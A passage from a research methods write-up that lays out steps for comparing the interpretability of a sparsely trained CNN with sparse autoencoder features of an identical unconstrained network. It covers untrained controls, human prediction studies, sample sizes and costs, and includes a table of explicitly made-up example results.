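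3. Train autoencoders on the corresponding layer of the twin. Compare them with the sparse layer at the same average number of active units per image, or plot the results over a range if the numbers can't be matched. Put each reconstruction back into the twin and record the accuracy that remains.
4. Repeat both analyses on untrained copies, setting the thresholds of the untrained sparse network so that it reaches the same density.
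5. Test both routes on data with known patterns or marked parts, scoring the same number of positions for each.
6. Edit features in both networks after writing down the expected change in the output. Make edits of the same size to randomly chosen active features as a control.
7. Have people predict where or when units will respond to new images, without telling them which network a unit comes from.
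8. Add up the computing time for every run, including failed settings, and the hours people spent inspecting units. List the cost of the unconstrained network separately, because someone who already has one doesn't pay it again.

The untrained sparse network in step 4 may do better than expected. A random filter with a very high threshold responds only to the few patches that resemble it most, and those patches may look alike to a person. People could then predict the filter's responses even though it was never trained.

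Step 7 should use the same rule to select units from both networks, because the units in one don't correspond to those in the other. Colin and colleagues used the same 559 images for every model and, for each image, tested the three features that mattered most to the model's answer. Adding a random sample of units would show whether the less important ones are readable too. The examples should include images that activate the unit weakly, and some trials should use uninformative examples to measure the baseline.

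When the number of responses is limited, it is better to test more units than to collect more judgements of each one. In a pilot by Colin and colleagues, the averages from repeated samples of 60 units had a standard deviation of 0.006 around the result for all 80. With all 80 units but only three judgements of each, the standard deviation was 0.028. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they needed 86 units per network to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. For each network and type of example, they recruited 63 people and paid them $2.79 each, a total of about $176 before fees and rejected responses. For most research groups, that is probably much less than the cost of training the networks.

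The following made-up results show why all the controls matter.

| Units tested | Correct human predictions |
|---|---|
| Channels of the sparse network | 84% |
| Autoencoder features of the twin | 81% |
| Ordinary channels of the twin | 72% |
| Channels of an untrained sparse network | 70% |
| Any units, with uninformative examples | 56% |

Training for sparsity appears to gain 12 points over the twin's ordinary channels but only three over the autoencoder, and the three-point gain could disappear with other seeds. The sparse network exceeds the baseline by 28 points, but the untrained network accounts for 14 of them, so only the other 14 reflect learning.

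CNN researchers have carried out several of these steps separately. Gupta and colleagues used several seeds and a shared architecture, Kurtz and colleagues matched accuracy, and Djoumessi and Berens applied the same measures to both routes. Wu compared a sparse network with the principal components of an ordinary one, which came closest to the full comparison.

None of the CNN studies covered so far trained a sparse autoencoder on an otherwise identical network without the sparsity constraint. Nor did any of them use untrained copies as a control, have people predict the responses of units from both routes, or compare the total resources each route requires. DigitCircle would be a good place to start, since training is quick and the correct motifs are known.
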